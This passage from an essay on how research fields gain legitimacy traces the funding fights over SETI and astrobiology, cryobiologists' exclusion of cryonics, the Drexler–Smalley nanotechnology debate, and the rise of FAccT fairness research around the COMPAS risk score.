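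The survey also had no established discipline behind it. It used radio telescopes to study a question about life, and neither biologists nor astronomers fully adopted it. One observer told Garber that the average radio astronomer saw SETI as a distraction. Some planetary scientists resented its move into their division because it brought no money of its own, and some did not want its reputation to affect their own projects. Seventy scientists were willing to sign a petition, but no group of scientists would have lost posts or students if the survey closed.

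Garber relied heavily on interviews and emails with people who had worked on the survey, so he is kinder to them than to Bryan. One critic he did interview, the former Senate staff member Kevin Kelly, said that only the elitist people who worked on the project supported it. The Academy gave only a qualified endorsement in 1991, calling the subject speculative and asking for especially careful peer review.

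Biologists probably played a smaller part in the cancellation than some SETI supporters think. IEET's *Evolutionary Contingency and the Search for Life Elsewhere* (2012), the summary of a talk at Oxford, says Simpson's argument "arguably fueled the most serious opposition" to SETI and its funding. The politicians Garber quotes talked about tabloids, Martians and the deficit. Bryan did complain that the survey had found nothing, but it was only one year into a ten-year plan. Scientists' support had helped in 1982, when a senator was willing to listen. In Hambrick and Chen's terms, SETI researchers had won legitimacy from many scientists, but Congress controlled the money.

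### The Martian meteorite and NASA's institute

Politicians became much more interested in extraterrestrial life less than three years later. In August 1996 David McKay of NASA's Johnson Space Center and his colleagues announced that a meteorite from Mars might contain traces of ancient life. An American expedition had found the rock, ALH84001, in Antarctica in 1984. McKay's team pointed to organic molecules, magnetic grains like those some bacteria make, and tiny shapes that looked like fossil microbes. Other scientists soon offered explanations that did not involve life, and the claim remains unproven. In December 1996, Vice President Al Gore chaired a meeting of experts on what extraterrestrial life would mean for science and society.

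The claim that a Martian meteorite contained signs of life was as uncertain as the claims of SETI researchers, but it concerned an object that scientists could examine. Geologists could estimate the temperature at which its minerals had formed, and chemists could check whether its organic molecules had seeped in from the Antarctic ice. They already had laboratories for such work and could do it without accepting the claim.

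Other discoveries made life elsewhere seem less far-fetched. From the 1970s, biologists found communities of organisms around hot vents on the sea floor and microbes in rock deep underground, suggesting that a planet might support life without a mild surface. In 1995 astronomers discovered a planet orbiting the Sun-like star 51 Pegasi. By July 2013 they had confirmed more than 800 planets around other stars, and they have found thousands since. These discoveries gave astrobiologists many more places to look for life, though they did not show that it exists beyond Earth.

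NASA started a formal astrobiology program in 1996. Goldin, who had been unable to save SETI, thought biology was in some ways the future of space exploration and urged his staff to study it. In 1998 he set up the NASA Astrobiology Institute, which Garber calls a "virtual" institute because its members collaborated with NASA funding while keeping their posts at universities and research centres. It had more than 700 scientists at 15 sites when Garber revised his history, around 2013. NASA closed the institute at the end of 2019 and now supports large teams through consortium grants.

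Goldin's institute required much less of universities than a new discipline usually does. A geology professor could join a team and bring in a grant without the department having to create a chair of astrobiology. NASA's research road maps also divided a vast question into familiar tasks. A chemist could study how the building blocks of life form, a geologist could look for signs of early organisms in ancient rocks, and a biologist could investigate microbes in hot springs. They could all publish results even if nobody found life on another planet.

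Astrobiologists answered Simpson's objection that exobiology had not shown its subject matter existed by widening their subject to include life on Earth. The meteorite gave them publicity at a useful moment, but it doesn't fully explain their success, because the funding continued after most scientists had come to doubt McKay's claim. NASA had also funded exobiology for more than 35 years, so its managers already knew many of the researchers they could give grants to.

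### SETI on private money

Oliver meanwhile raised money for SETI from wealthy people in Silicon Valley he knew from his years at Hewlett-Packard. Donors included William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore of Intel and, from outside California, Paul Allen of Microsoft. Their gifts went to the SETI Institute, a California non-profit that had been a NASA contractor, and NASA lent the equipment. Between 1995 and 2004 the institute's Project Phoenix observed about 800 stars, close to the thousand NASA had planned, but nobody could afford to continue the survey of the whole sky.

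Allen later gave $25 million towards an array of 350 dishes. The institute raised as much again, enough for the first 42, which began operating in 2007. In April 2011 the institute had to shut them down after the National Science Foundation and the state of California cut support for the university laboratory that helped to run them. A public appeal raised $200,000, and a contract with the Air Force allowed the array to restart that December. In 2015 the Breakthrough Listen project promised up to $100 million for SETI over ten years.

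The SETI Institute itself entered astrobiology, the more respectable field. In the mid-1990s it divided its work into separate centres for SETI and astrobiology, and NASA gave its scientists small grants for astrobiology. Garber thinks the institute may have separated the two so that its astrobiology work, and the institute, could survive another political attack.

### Whether SETI belongs to astrobiology

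NASA's 2008 road map for astrobiology still left some room for SETI, since it included identifying "biosignatures of distant technologies". In its 2015 strategy for the field, NASA wrote that "traditional SETI is not part of astrobiology" and added that private sources were funding it well. From 2015 to 2017, the agency's annual calls for research proposals mentioned SETI only to exclude it. The exclusions were in the sections on exobiology and on planets around other stars, the two where a SETI researcher would most naturally have applied.

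In *SETI is Part of Astrobiology* (2018), Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, argued against this exclusion. He started from the usual definition of astrobiology as the study of the origin, evolution, distribution and future of life in the universe. He argued that radio transmissions, industrial pollution and space probes, which he called technosignatures, are among the most obvious signs of life on Earth today, so a search for signs of life that leaves them out contradicts the definition. He saw no reason to assume that traces of microbes (biosignatures) would be easier to detect. A gas in a planet's atmosphere might come from living things or from rocks, whereas a clearly artificial signal would be hard to explain without technology.

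Wright also listed the misunderstandings that he thought had kept SETI out. One was that decades of silence had shown there was nothing to find. He replied that astronomers had examined only a tiny part of what radio telescopes can search. By one estimate, they had spent less than 24 hours in total observing the spot where the "Wow!" signal, the most famous candidate, had appeared. If a transmitter there sends one pulse a day, they could easily have missed another pulse.

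Another objection was that SETI produces nothing until it succeeds. Wright answered that several suspected alien signals had turned out to be new kinds of natural object, including pulsars, which are spinning stars that emit regular radio pulses. This is a weaker reply, because the astronomers who discovered pulsars were not looking for aliens. The discovery shows the value of watching the sky with good instruments, which radio astronomers do anyway. Unlike an astrobiologist who studies hot springs, a young SETI researcher cannot be fairly sure of a publishable result.

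The exclusion of SETI was boundary work of the kind Gieryn described. Wright pointed out that who pays for research is not a scientific criterion, and by his account Breakthrough Listen had spent far less than it promised. Astrobiologists had escaped the charge that their field had no subject matter, and NASA officials then treated SETI as too speculative to be grouped with astrobiology. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), by Wright and Michael Oman-Reagan, calls such arguments an "excuse" because NASA does not apply them to astrobiology or the search for dark matter. The paper adds that SETI has one advantage over dark matter research, since we know that at least one technological species exists.

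NASA's officials probably also had a practical motive. Bryan had shown how easily a joke about Martians could end a program, and astrobiologists had more money to lose than SETI researchers ever had. But not all astrobiologists agreed that SETI was separate from their field, and some had included it in a 2016 introduction to astrobiology. Wright's definition also settles less than he hoped, because a funding panel can accept that SETI is part of astrobiology and still decide that a study of Martian rocks is a better use of its money.

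Wright wanted SETI researchers to compete for the same grants as other astrobiologists, not to form a separate discipline as the founders of complexity science had wanted to do. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018), written by a committee of SETI researchers, likewise defines SETI as "a subfield of astrobiology". Wright and the committee were asking for something close to absorption. Wright wrote that only a handful of people still practised SETI and that there was almost no way to train more. With so few researchers, there were few developed proposals to send to NASA, which made the subject look even weaker.

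### "Technosignatures" at NASA

By 2018 SETI had a supporter in Congress, Representative Lamar Smith of Texas. He had already helped to remove an explicit ban on SETI that had been in the National Science Foundation's call for proposals since 1993, as Tarter recalls in Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*. The House version of NASA's budget for the next year used the word "technosignatures" and would have required the agency to search for them. In September 2018 NASA invited researchers to a three-day workshop in Houston to discuss what earlier searches had ruled out and what the agency could contribute. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), edited by Wright and Dawn Gelino, is the workshop's report.

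Researchers adopted the new word partly because it was more accurate. "SETI" makes many people think of radio messages or the SETI Institute, while "technosignatures" plainly includes polluted atmospheres and abandoned probes. The new word was also easier to use inside NASA. *Searches for Technosignatures* (2019) reports that Michael New, a senior NASA research official, said at the workshop that "SETI" still reminded people there of the cancelled survey. He thought the newer term did not "provoke as many antibodies". The 1992 change of name had not stopped Bryan, but it had covered the same large radio search. In 2018 researchers could offer a less conspicuous search that used data NASA was already collecting.

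NASA sponsored a second workshop in August 2020 to write a research agenda. One of the papers that followed, *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022), reviews what existing and planned spacecraft designed for other purposes could detect. Using these spacecraft costs little and gives critics no separate budget line to attack, but it leaves SETI researchers dependent on other people's instruments. *Searches for Technosignatures* described the subject as still "somewhat homeless" at NASA a year after the agency had invited it back.

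### NASA's grants and budgets in 2025 and 2026

The bigger threat to astrobiology has recently come from cuts to NASA science as a whole. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed to reduce NASA's science budget by 47 percent. Congress rejected the proposal and provided $7.25 billion for 2026, only 1 percent less than before. According to *NASA is funded. Now what?* (Kiraly and Koeppel, 2026), the law, which President Trump signed on 23 January, singled out the planned Habitable Worlds Observatory for support. But Kiraly (2026) says in *You just saved NASA's budget* that before Congress voted, officials used the proposal to shrink competitive research programs and press more than 4,000 employees to leave.

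In April 2026 the administration tried again with a cut of 46 percent, to $3.9 billion. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) compares the proposal line by line with earlier budgets and counts 53 missions that would probably end, including ten in planetary science and ten in astrophysics. Dreier and Kiraly work for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration and once paid for SETI searches. NASA had not confirmed their list. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he supported the president's proposals (Wattles, 2026, *As 4 astronauts aim to make history at the moon, Trump recommends slashing NASA's budget*).

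In 2026, NASA gave Pablo Sobron of the SETI Institute a small grant for a way to survey resources on other worlds. It was one of 18 awards for early-stage technology, worth $3.2 million in total. Another will pay for a study of how to map continents on distant planets. None of the award titles NASA lists mentions a search for extraterrestrial technology.

In October 2026 NASA officials told a National Academies committee that they would spread astrobiology across the agency's science programs. Keith Cowing, a former NASA space biologist who runs an astrobiology news site, reported in *NASA Is Forfeiting Its Global Astrobiology Leadership* (2026) that this left the committee confused and worried. He thought the wider reach was good but feared that astrobiology would become "just another thing that missions do". Nicky Fox, NASA's head of science, denied on 26 October that the agency would cancel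 its astrobiology program. *NASA Comments On The Future Of Astrobiology* (Cowing, 2026) printed her answer. She said that the consortium grants would continue, but confirmed that NASA had merged its exobiology grants with others into a single program, Solar System Science, to encourage projects that cross the usual divisions.

Exobiologists will now apply to the same program as people who study how planets form. Those who work on rocks or organic chemistry should manage, since planetary scientists already understand and respect such research. The merger may be harder on biologists whose questions don't interest the rest of the panel. NASA's next ten-year strategy for astrobiology is due in December 2026, and Cowing expects the reorganization to make the strategy's findings irrelevant before they are published.

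## Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

SETI researchers lost their NASA funding, but they could still publish in astronomy journals and join astronomers' societies. Two other groups had more trouble with scientists in neighboring fields. Cryonicists freeze people who have just died, hoping that future doctors can revive them. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, voted to keep cryonicists out of their professional society. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology proposed machines that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. Chemists and materials scientists set the proposal aside but used the name "nanotechnology" for their own research.

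The two fields were connected early on. Cryonicists needed a way to repair the damage that freezing causes, and tiny machines looked like the best candidate. Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which made molecular nanotechnology widely known, had a chapter on cryonics, according to *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a post on CASTAC's anthropology blog.

### How cryobiologists turned against cryonics

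Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, proposed cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964), and his followers began freezing people within a few years. Most of what we know about the cryobiologists' response comes from cryonicists. The fullest account is Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin calls himself one of the "generals" in the conflict and warns readers about his prejudices. *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (2016), by the sociologist Shoffstall, is a more detached history of the early years, but it too depends on records that cryonicists hold, including Darwin's archive.

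By Darwin's account, cryobiologists were divided at first. In July 1968 the Cryonics Society of New York unexpectedly had to freeze its first patient, and its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave practical advice. Rowe later became a harsh critic, often repeating the remark that believing in cryonics is like believing you can turn hamburger back into a cow. In March 1969 five cryobiologists still sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign. One of them, Armand Karow, had taken cryonicists' money for research on freezing rat hearts, and he believed he lost a place on the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of this.

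Some of Darwin's later claims are harder to check. He says that Harold Meryman, a president of the Society for Cryobiology, threatened in the late 1970s to organize a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for frozen bodies unless it stopped supplying cryonicists. His source was a manager at the company who wanted to remain anonymous.

Darwin also reports that a colleague thought Darwin's slide show had led to the formal exclusion. In June 1981 a session chairman at the society's meeting in St. Louis invited Darwin to show how cryonicists froze people. About 15 people watched. Rumours then spread that his pictures of chest surgery had shown severed heads, and the society's officers worried about what a reporter would have made of the pictures. But cryobiologists already had a better reason to distrust cryonicists. Shoffstall recounts that in 1979 nine abandoned and decomposed bodies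 were found in a cryonics society's vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, California.

### The 1982 by-law

In September 1982 the Society for Cryobiology adopted a policy statement on cryonics together with new by-laws. *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) reproduces several drafts, which show how the society's case against cryonics changed. All of the drafts come from the website of Alcor, a cryonics organization.

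| Version | Chance of reviving a frozen person | Freezing people for money |
|---|---|---|
| Meryman's draft, September 1981 | Declines to discuss how remote it is | Closer to fraud than to faith or science |
| Another draft by Meryman | Zero | More fraud than faith |
| David Pegg's revision, March 1982 | "Infinitesimally low" | Unfounded optimism at best, fraud at worst |
| Adopted statement, 1982 | The necessary knowledge does not yet exist | Not mentioned |

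The society toned down its statement after Darwin threatened to sue over the word "fraud". The adopted version says that freezing the dead is "an act of faith, not science". This is easier to defend than a forecast that revival has zero chance of working, because it concerns only what people know now. But it does not address the main disagreement, since cryonicists were betting that somebody would eventually learn to revive a frozen body and did not claim that anyone could do so yet.

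About 180 of the society's 395 members voted, and more than 90 percent of them approved both measures. The new rule allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse or expel anyone whose conduct they considered harmful to the society, and it gave freezing the dead for later revival as an example of such conduct. The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) still contain the rule, so we don't have to rely on cryonicists' accounts of it.

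The society also rejected work on other subjects. At its 1985 meeting, cryonicists presented experiments in which they had cooled dogs and replaced their blood. Darwin quotes minutes in which the board told the journal not to publish the abstracts because publication would harm the society. A later vice-president said on television that reviewers had found the work unscientific, but that reason does not appear in the minutes.

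Darwin also quotes a letter that Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, wrote to its lawyer the following year. Mazur feared that association with cryonics would damage cryobiologists' careers and cause members to leave. He worried little about people who privately shared the cryonicists' aims but otherwise did ordinary cryobiology. This is boundary work in Gieryn's sense, directed more at public association than at private belief.

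The society removed the rule in December 2017. Its 2018 statement still places cryonics outside science but calls it "speculation or hope" instead of faith. A headline in the cryonicists' magazine, Cryonics (2018), described the society as no longer "openly hostile".

### What freezing does to cells

Cryobiologists had strong reasons to doubt cryonics, though not always the ones they gave in public. When tissue cools slowly, ice forms first in the fluid around the cells. Water then flows out of the cells and freezes outside, so the cells shrink but contain little ice. If the tissue cools too fast for the water to escape, the water freezes inside the cells and usually kills them.

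In a 1990 television debate with Darwin, Alan Trounson, an expert on freezing embryos, said that ice would destroy the inside of a frozen brain's cells. In his article, Darwin disputes this by citing a review by Mazur, who was unsympathetic to cryonics. By Mazur's figures, ice forms inside embryos when they cool faster than about 3°C per minute. Cryonicists cooled their patients much more slowly, at about 0.06°C per minute, so Darwin seems to have been right that the ice would form outside the cells. But cells can also die from losing too much water, and according to the 1981 draft, there was no confirmed report of anyone successfully preserving a whole animal organ by freezing.

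Cryonicists answered that future doctors would repair the damage at the level of molecules. When they said this at the society's 1985 meeting in Wisconsin, a cryobiologist shouted that it was "pure science fiction".

### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler's idea started from living cells, where ribosomes make proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genes specify. He thought engineers could build devices, which he called assemblers, to do similar work with many more materials. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and rely on random collisions to bring them together. An assembler would instead hold a reactive molecule and move it to the exact spot where it should bond.

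In one proposed step, a tool pushes a small carbon fragment into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool then turns 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the fragment to it, and pulls away to break the other.

A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10^23 atoms, so a device that placed a million atoms a second would need 6 × 10^17 seconds, or about 19 billion years. But if assemblers could copy themselves, 48 doublings would turn one into about 280 trillion, which together could place the same number of atoms in under an hour. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth.

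Eric Drexler had published a technical paper on molecular nanotechnology in 1981, but his full analysis, *Nanosystems*, appeared only in 1992, six years after his popular book, *Engines of Creation*. By then he was describing something more like a factory, in which fixed machines pass parts along conveyors.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. Putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. Smalley gave two reasons:

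- **Fat fingers.** Several atoms take part in a chemical reaction, and an assembler would need a finger to control each one. The fingers also consist of atoms, so there would not be room for all of them.
- **Sticky fingers.** An atom that bonds to a finger may not let go when the finger reaches the right place.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced this letter and three further ones to readers of *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place during a reaction and so need no separate control. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes already work without fingers.

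Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the assembler would get its enzymes. He also said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. An assembler would therefore have to use enzymes and be limited to materials like those in living things, or use a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered.

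Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He argued that chemists already made diamond and semiconductors without them, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley was not persuaded. He compared chemistry to love, since you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that a robot arm would certainly cause reactions, but mostly the wrong ones, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

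Smalley did not prove that assemblers are impossible. His original finger argument addressed a machine Drexler had not proposed, and he offered no calculation showing that few reactions would be usable. He also overstated enzymes' need for water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. In a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse this part of Smalley's case.

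Drexler did not prove that assemblers are possible either. He relied on theory and computer models, and nobody had built an assembler. His claim that the reactions would be reliable applied to "suitably chosen reactants", but a factory needs a set of such reactions with very few errors. At one error per million steps, an object with a billion parts would contain about a thousand errors. Drexler said his analysis had survived ten years of scrutiny, which is reassuring only if enough chemists had tried to refute it.

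Both men also cared about the effect on the public. Smalley thought frightening stories threatened support for nanotechnology. He had recently read 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed self-copying robots were possible, and told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler thought false reassurance would eventually cause a backlash against scientists.

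In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) analyse the exchange as boundary work and argue that it was more than a scientific disagreement. They give a large role to "para-scientific" media, publications between research journals and the general press. Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to define the field, but its editors also used them to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposing views. The format supports this reading. The editors asked whether assemblers were physically possible, a yes-or-no question. A chemist might more usefully have asked which reactions a machine could perform and how often they would fail.

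### Who kept the word "nanotechnology"

Drexler had popularized the word "nanotechnology" as a name for work on assemblers, but by 2003 people were using it for so many other things that he called his own goal "molecular manufacturing" instead. President Clinton had announced the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. It defined nanotechnology mainly by size, as work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), so a chemist who made carbon nanotubes or a materials scientist who developed coatings could qualify without changing research programs. On 3 December 2003, President Bush signed a law that authorized $3.7 billion for such research over four years.

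The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, argued that politicians who discussed nanotechnology's potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing rather than products like stain-resistant trousers. If so, Drexler's vision helped raise money for people who rejected it. Smalley himself told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him on nanotechnology. The chemists did not absorb Drexler's field, because they took the name and the money but did not take up the question of how to build an assembler.

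Drexler had urged Smalley to support an independent scientific review, and the 2003 law called for one. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it in 2006. Its committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make, though it did not call such systems impossible. It favoured funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. That standard was reasonable but hard for Drexler's supporters to meet, since most of the people with suitable laboratories were chemists working on other things.

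### Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy

A decade later, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, included cryonics and molecular nanotechnology in a study of how donors had helped young fields grow. For *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because good sources existed and partly because they resembled research on risks from advanced AI as the organization saw it in mid-2016. He read or skimmed published histories and wrote down his impressions, studying bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly. His choice of cases suited a funder looking for advice, but it cannot show how often new fields run into such trouble.

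Muehlhauser found that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had grown especially slowly. Cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s. He noted that advocates of both fields had appealed to the public before doing much technical work, and had spoken dismissively about scientists in neighboring fields. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates received and worked to exclude them. He thought this may have slowed the growth of both fields, but stressed that he was very uncertain. The questionable feasibility of the fields' main claims might fully explain the slow growth.

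There is good evidence that cryobiologists resented cryonicists. Pegg, for example, complained that the media ignored his serious work in favour of the "cadaver freezers". There is weaker evidence that cryonicists provoked this resentment by insulting cryobiologists. Muehlhauser took most of his account of the exclusion from Darwin, who says that cryonicists stayed polite until well into the 1970s and became aggressive only after cryobiologists had attacked them. Darwin has an obvious interest in saying so. But some cryobiologists were still helping cryonicists four years after Ettinger's book came out, so popular outreach alone did not cause the break.

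The founders of bioethics also annoyed an established profession, but their field won acceptance in the United States. From 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left ethical questions largely to each doctor's conscience. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Theologians and philosophers took up the subject, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other funders by the end of the 1970s. Bioethicists were available when courts and government commissions needed experts, and 84 percent of medical schools required a course by 1984. Many doctors disliked this but had little to offer in its place. The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says that medical societies in Europe had kept their authority over ethics and that bioethicists there remained second-rank.

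Cryobiologists and chemists, by contrast, were already working on their subjects, and they ran the laboratories in which anyone would have to test the newcomers' claims. No court or hospital needed an answer about revival or assemblers, whereas a bioethicist could advise a hospital on who should get a scarce treatment that week. Cryonicists and Drexler's supporters could offer only results that might be decades away. Nobody has yet built an assembler or revived a mammal from the temperatures at which cryonicists store their patients.

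## AI ethics and fairness

Unlike cryonicists and Drexler's supporters, researchers on fairness in AI began with technology that people were already using, in this case computer programs that helped judges, lenders and employers make decisions. Many of these programs relied on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. If people discriminated in the past cases, the predictions may repeat that discrimination. The researchers wanted to prevent such harm, as conservation biologists wanted to prevent extinctions, but first they had to interest the computer scientists who designed the programs.

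### From a workshop to a conference

In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held a one-day workshop in Montreal at the main machine learning conference, now called NeurIPS. The announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited a report to President Obama that had warned that decisions based on big data could discriminate even if nobody intended it. The report had also asked for more "technical expertise to stop discrimination", so the organizers could show that somebody in government wanted this research. They also presented it as a source of new computational problems, and asked "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" Machine learning researchers could work on that question with the methods they already used.

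The mathematician Cathy O'Neil left her job in 2011 to study whether big data models were fair and accountable. As far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about such questions at the time. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, she was excited that a workshop on them had happened at all. The workshop returned in later years, and other researchers started similar ones on language processing and recommender systems.

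In February 2018 these groups met at an independent conference at New York University's law school. According to FAccT, as the conference is now called, the organizers expected more than 450 people, although the program had only 17 peer-reviewed papers. Google, Facebook and the MacArthur Foundation were among the funders. The Association for Computing Machinery, which had published the first model degree in computer science, became the conference's parent body in 2019.

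The first conference mixed mathematics with studies of real systems. Its two prizes went to a theoretical paper on how much accuracy a program must lose to be fair, and to a study of a program that helped screen calls to a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania. PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* also contains *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about roughly a third of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

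FAccT (2019) defined the field's scope in its strategic plan. It aimed to be a top publication venue for both computer scientists and other scholars, and to "avoid being an island". It excluded work that did not engage deeply with social problems. It also excluded "purely hypothetical" problems, which left little room for research on the future systems that worry many AI safety researchers.

### Formal definitions and the COMPAS dispute

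Computer scientists had proposed definitions of fairness before the conference existed. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues required a program to treat similar people similarly. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (NeurIPS 2016), Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro suggested that a program should make errors at the same rate in different groups. Such work was emulation in Hambrick and Chen's sense, because machine learning referees could judge it by their usual standards.

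The choice between definitions soon mattered in a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe. American courts used it to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years.

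| ProPublica's figures for Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row shows. Both sides had correct numbers, but they were measuring different things.

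In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the company could not easily have satisfied both demands. Suppose a program labels some people "high risk". Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the program's precision, the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to label. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the label anyway. In any group,

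FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, and the program has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A, base rate 0.5 | Group B, base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (the row above divided by 0.7) | 500 | 300 |
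| Labelled high risk by mistake | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

The program is equally precise in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label in group A as in group B. Equalizing the false positive rates would require giving up equal precision or equal miss rates. One way is to let precision in group B fall to 50 percent, so that the program labels 210 of its members correctly and 210 wrongly. Another is to label far fewer people in group A, but then the program misses 70 percent of that group's reoffenders. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program produces no false positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that assign each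 person a probability.

These proofs helped the field's standing a good deal. Like Turing's proof about programs that never stop, they set a limit that no designer could escape, and they appeared during a controversy that newspapers were covering. However, they do not settle which kind of error matters more, which depends on how one weighs a person wrongly kept in jail against a crime that detention would have prevented. The formula also takes the base rate as given. ProPublica had to count new charges, not crimes, so if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing.

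### The objection to abstraction

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) reported that the basic science of the subject was still at an early stage despite a surge of interest. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argued that the field had a more basic problem. Computer scientists normally separate a problem from its surroundings so that they can solve it in general. Selbst and colleagues thought that fairness belonged to those surroundings.

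They described several traps that follow from this habit. A researcher may prove that a risk score is fair without accounting for the judge, who can follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others. A definition of fairness that suits hiring may be wrong for criminal courts. Fairness can also depend on whether people had a chance to contest a decision, which a table of error rates cannot show. Researchers may overlook that the best answer is sometimes not to build the program.

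Selbst and colleagues belonged to the field. Friedler had been a chair of the first conference's program committee, and she and Venkatasubramanian had published mathematical work on fairness. The group wanted computer scientists to study the social setting more closely without giving up mathematics.

*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), by Rediet Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and others, replied that formal work can measure a problem and force people to say exactly what they want a decision to achieve. Such work can also show that a technical fix will not work, and draw attention to an old injustice by finding it in a new computer system. The COMPAS dispute supports this argument. Courts had used risk assessments for decades, but the exact error rates gave the public something specific to argue about. The proofs also showed that a better program would not satisfy everyone.

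Still, only a narrow part of the subject became tractable. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers published at the conference from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 69 percent dealt with fairness and only 26 percent with accountability. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few considered whether the procedure was fair. Of 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 13 used COMPAS, so researchers were still testing general methods on arrest records from a single Florida county. Papers from law, ethics and the social sciences did become more common over the four years, which suggests that the critics had some effect.

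### Who takes part and who pays

Laufer and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 918 of the conference's authors, reviewers and organizers. Only 60 replied, so the answers are better evidence of which worries exist than of how common they are. Three quarters of those who replied had a background in science or engineering. Of the 54 who described their politics, two thirds were liberal and none was conservative or libertarian. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave the conference 3.95 for exposing them to other disciplines but only 3.11 for how the mix of disciplines affected peer review. Some complained of open contempt for engineers. Others said that the papers rarely dealt with the problems of people harmed by algorithms, or that technology companies had too much influence.

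In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) pursued the complaint about companies by examining the conference's committees and sponsors and, more closely, one paper it published in 2021. In that paper, Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and his co-authors audited software made by Pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants. Pymetrics gave the auditors access to its source code. It also paid for the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive.

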